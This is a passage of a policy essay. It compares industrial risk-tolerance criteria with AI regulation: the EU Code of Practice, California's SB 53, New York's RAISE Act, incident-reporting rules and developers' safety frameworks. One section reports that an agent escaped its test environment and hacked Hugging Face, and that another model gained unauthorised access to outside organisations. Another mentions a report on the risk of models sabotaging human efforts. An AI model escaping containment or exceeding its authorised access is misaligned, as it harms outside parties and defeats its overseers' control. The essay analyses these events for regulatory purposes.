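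Suppose five companies sell models that give attackers the same help. Withdrawing any one model would not reduce the risk, so each company could claim that its own model adds none, even though the five together account for the whole increase. Stelling and colleagues warn that judging models this way could let standards weaken across the industry. Still, a company that withdrew its model alone would lose customers without making anyone safer, so a regulator has a reason to set the limit for all of them.

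HSE calls a risk tolerable if society is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits and is confident that somebody is controlling it properly. But HSE considers some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits.

Suppose a model saves 1,000 lives a year through better diagnosis but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so the model saves a net 900 lives a year on average. Yet if a regulator extended HSE's line far beyond its chart, the limit for 100,000 deaths would be 1 in 10 million a year, and the model's risk would be 10,000 times that. An assessor who looked only at expected deaths would therefore approve a model that the extended line would rule out. The people killed might also not be those who had benefited.

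HSE is stricter about proposed developments than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's annual risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its usual maximum for the public. One reason is that refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing development safer. The same reasoning supports a stricter limit before a model is released, when no customers depend on it yet.

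### Should a regulator enforce a number?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first define risk thresholds, then use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Koessler et al. define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

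A developer could apply this advice as follows. Suppose it will tolerate an added risk of at most 0.1 per cent a year for a certain kind of attack, and its assessors estimate the risk from models with three levels of ability:

| Level of help the model gives | Estimated added risk per year | If the estimate is five times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Explains textbook material | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Guides a graduate through each step | 0.08% | 0.4% |
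| Solves problems that stop experts | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The developer could release a model that guides graduates if it took the estimates at face value. But if it allows for a fivefold error, it should require extra safeguards before a model reaches that level. Staff testing the next model only need to find out which row it belongs in.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. Khlaaf and West (2025) share the concern about who decides, but are much more critical of current practice. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI companies and safety organisations have weakened the thresholds for AI by replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones. Nuclear and defence systems must meet thresholds that society accepted long ago, and Khlaaf and West see no reason to exempt general-purpose models that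 do the same jobs.

Their argument is strongest for the military uses that are its main subject. A regulator can define such a use, require the usual evidence, and bar the model from that use if the developer cannot supply the evidence. The argument is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because a product with no single purpose has no established threshold.

Others doubt that anyone could enforce a numerical risk limit. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 15,000 accident-free years to show from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 5,000 a year. A chemical company can instead calculate its risk from the failure rates of valves and pumps, but a general-purpose model has no comparable parts from which to calculate it.

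Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher estimate ran from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Under a limit of 1 per cent, a developer could pass by reporting its best guess, but a regulator who insisted on the upper end of the range would reject the model. An enforceable limit would therefore have to specify which point in the range counts and who makes the estimate.

Some risks may call for a prohibition instead. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, under which some dangers are intolerable at any level. A regulator can enforce a ban without calculating a probability, but must define the forbidden ability or action precisely enough to test for it.

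### What the European Union requires

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk by signing the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The code's chapter on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a process similar to an industrial risk assessment:

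- **Identify:** The provider lists the systemic risks that could come from the model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
- **Model:** It develops scenarios for each risk and works out how the harm could happen.
- **Estimate:** It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
- **Decide:** It compares the result with criteria it has already set, including a safety margin, and proceeds only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

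None of these steps requires a numerical probability. The code allows an estimate to be a word such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high". The provider also sets its own criteria, normally as tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Two providers could therefore both follow the code even if one tolerated a hundred times as much risk as the other.

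The code also requires "state of the art" methods for modelling and estimating risk. Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are.

The code is stricter than the offshore rules about changes after release. A provider must normally update its report on its most capable models every six months, while thorough reviews of a platform's safety case are five years apart. The provider must also update the report if the model's abilities or uses change enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk, and must state in advance what conditions would undermine that case.

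The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the experts cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed this threshold within a few years. Each provider could judge the risk from its own models acceptable without anyone adding up the total risk from all of them.

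The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for new models since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by an AI that no human is supervising.

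SB 53's figure of 50 resembles HSE's, but HSE also set a maximum frequency, while SB 53 does not limit how likely a catastrophe may be. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

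*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that acting too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

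The Carnegie report lists New York and Illinois among the states with similar frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish their safety plans but sets no maximum probability of disaster.

Both SB 53 and the British criterion count only deaths from a single event. In the earlier example of a billion conversations a day, the model caused ten harmful events daily. Even if each event killed one person, for a total of 3,650 deaths a year, neither threshold would apply.

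All three sets of rules require developers to report incidents, within these deadlines:

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
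| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. The provider must also report any pattern of related near misses it has detected. These reports should give regulators cases that never reach the news, but regulators would still need usage figures to calculate incident rates.

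### Do the rules cover testing before release?

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the AI Office demanded information from both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin as early as December.

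Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a closed test and attacks a real company does not clearly fall into either category. The code of practice calls for its signatories to assess risk throughout development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

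If the companies' defenders are right, the law does not cover the period before release, even though models have already attacked outsiders during that period. A developer could then comply fully while starting its risk assessment only at release.

### What developers say about their own limits

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. None of the twelve stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. A few gave figures for severity alone:

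| Source | Harm | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 50 or more deaths in one event | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |

An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53 and exceed xAI's figure, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory.

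The frameworks were also vague about safeguards. No developer committed to a measurable standard, such as jailbreaks succeeding in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. NVIDIA had a scoring formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but did not appear to connect it to particular scenarios.

The median developer scored 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic, scored 34 per cent. A developer that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent. These scores reflect SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain, and SaferAI promotes its own method of quantifying risk. They also measure written commitments, so a developer could be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The absence of a stated probability is easier to verify than the scores because anyone can read the frameworks, though developers may have revised them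 since.

Developers also publish assessments of individual models, which can be much more detailed than the frameworks. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage human efforts in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. It set out the evidence at length and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. A reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year, which is five times the British limit for 50 deaths, or 1 in a million, which is 1/200 of that limit.
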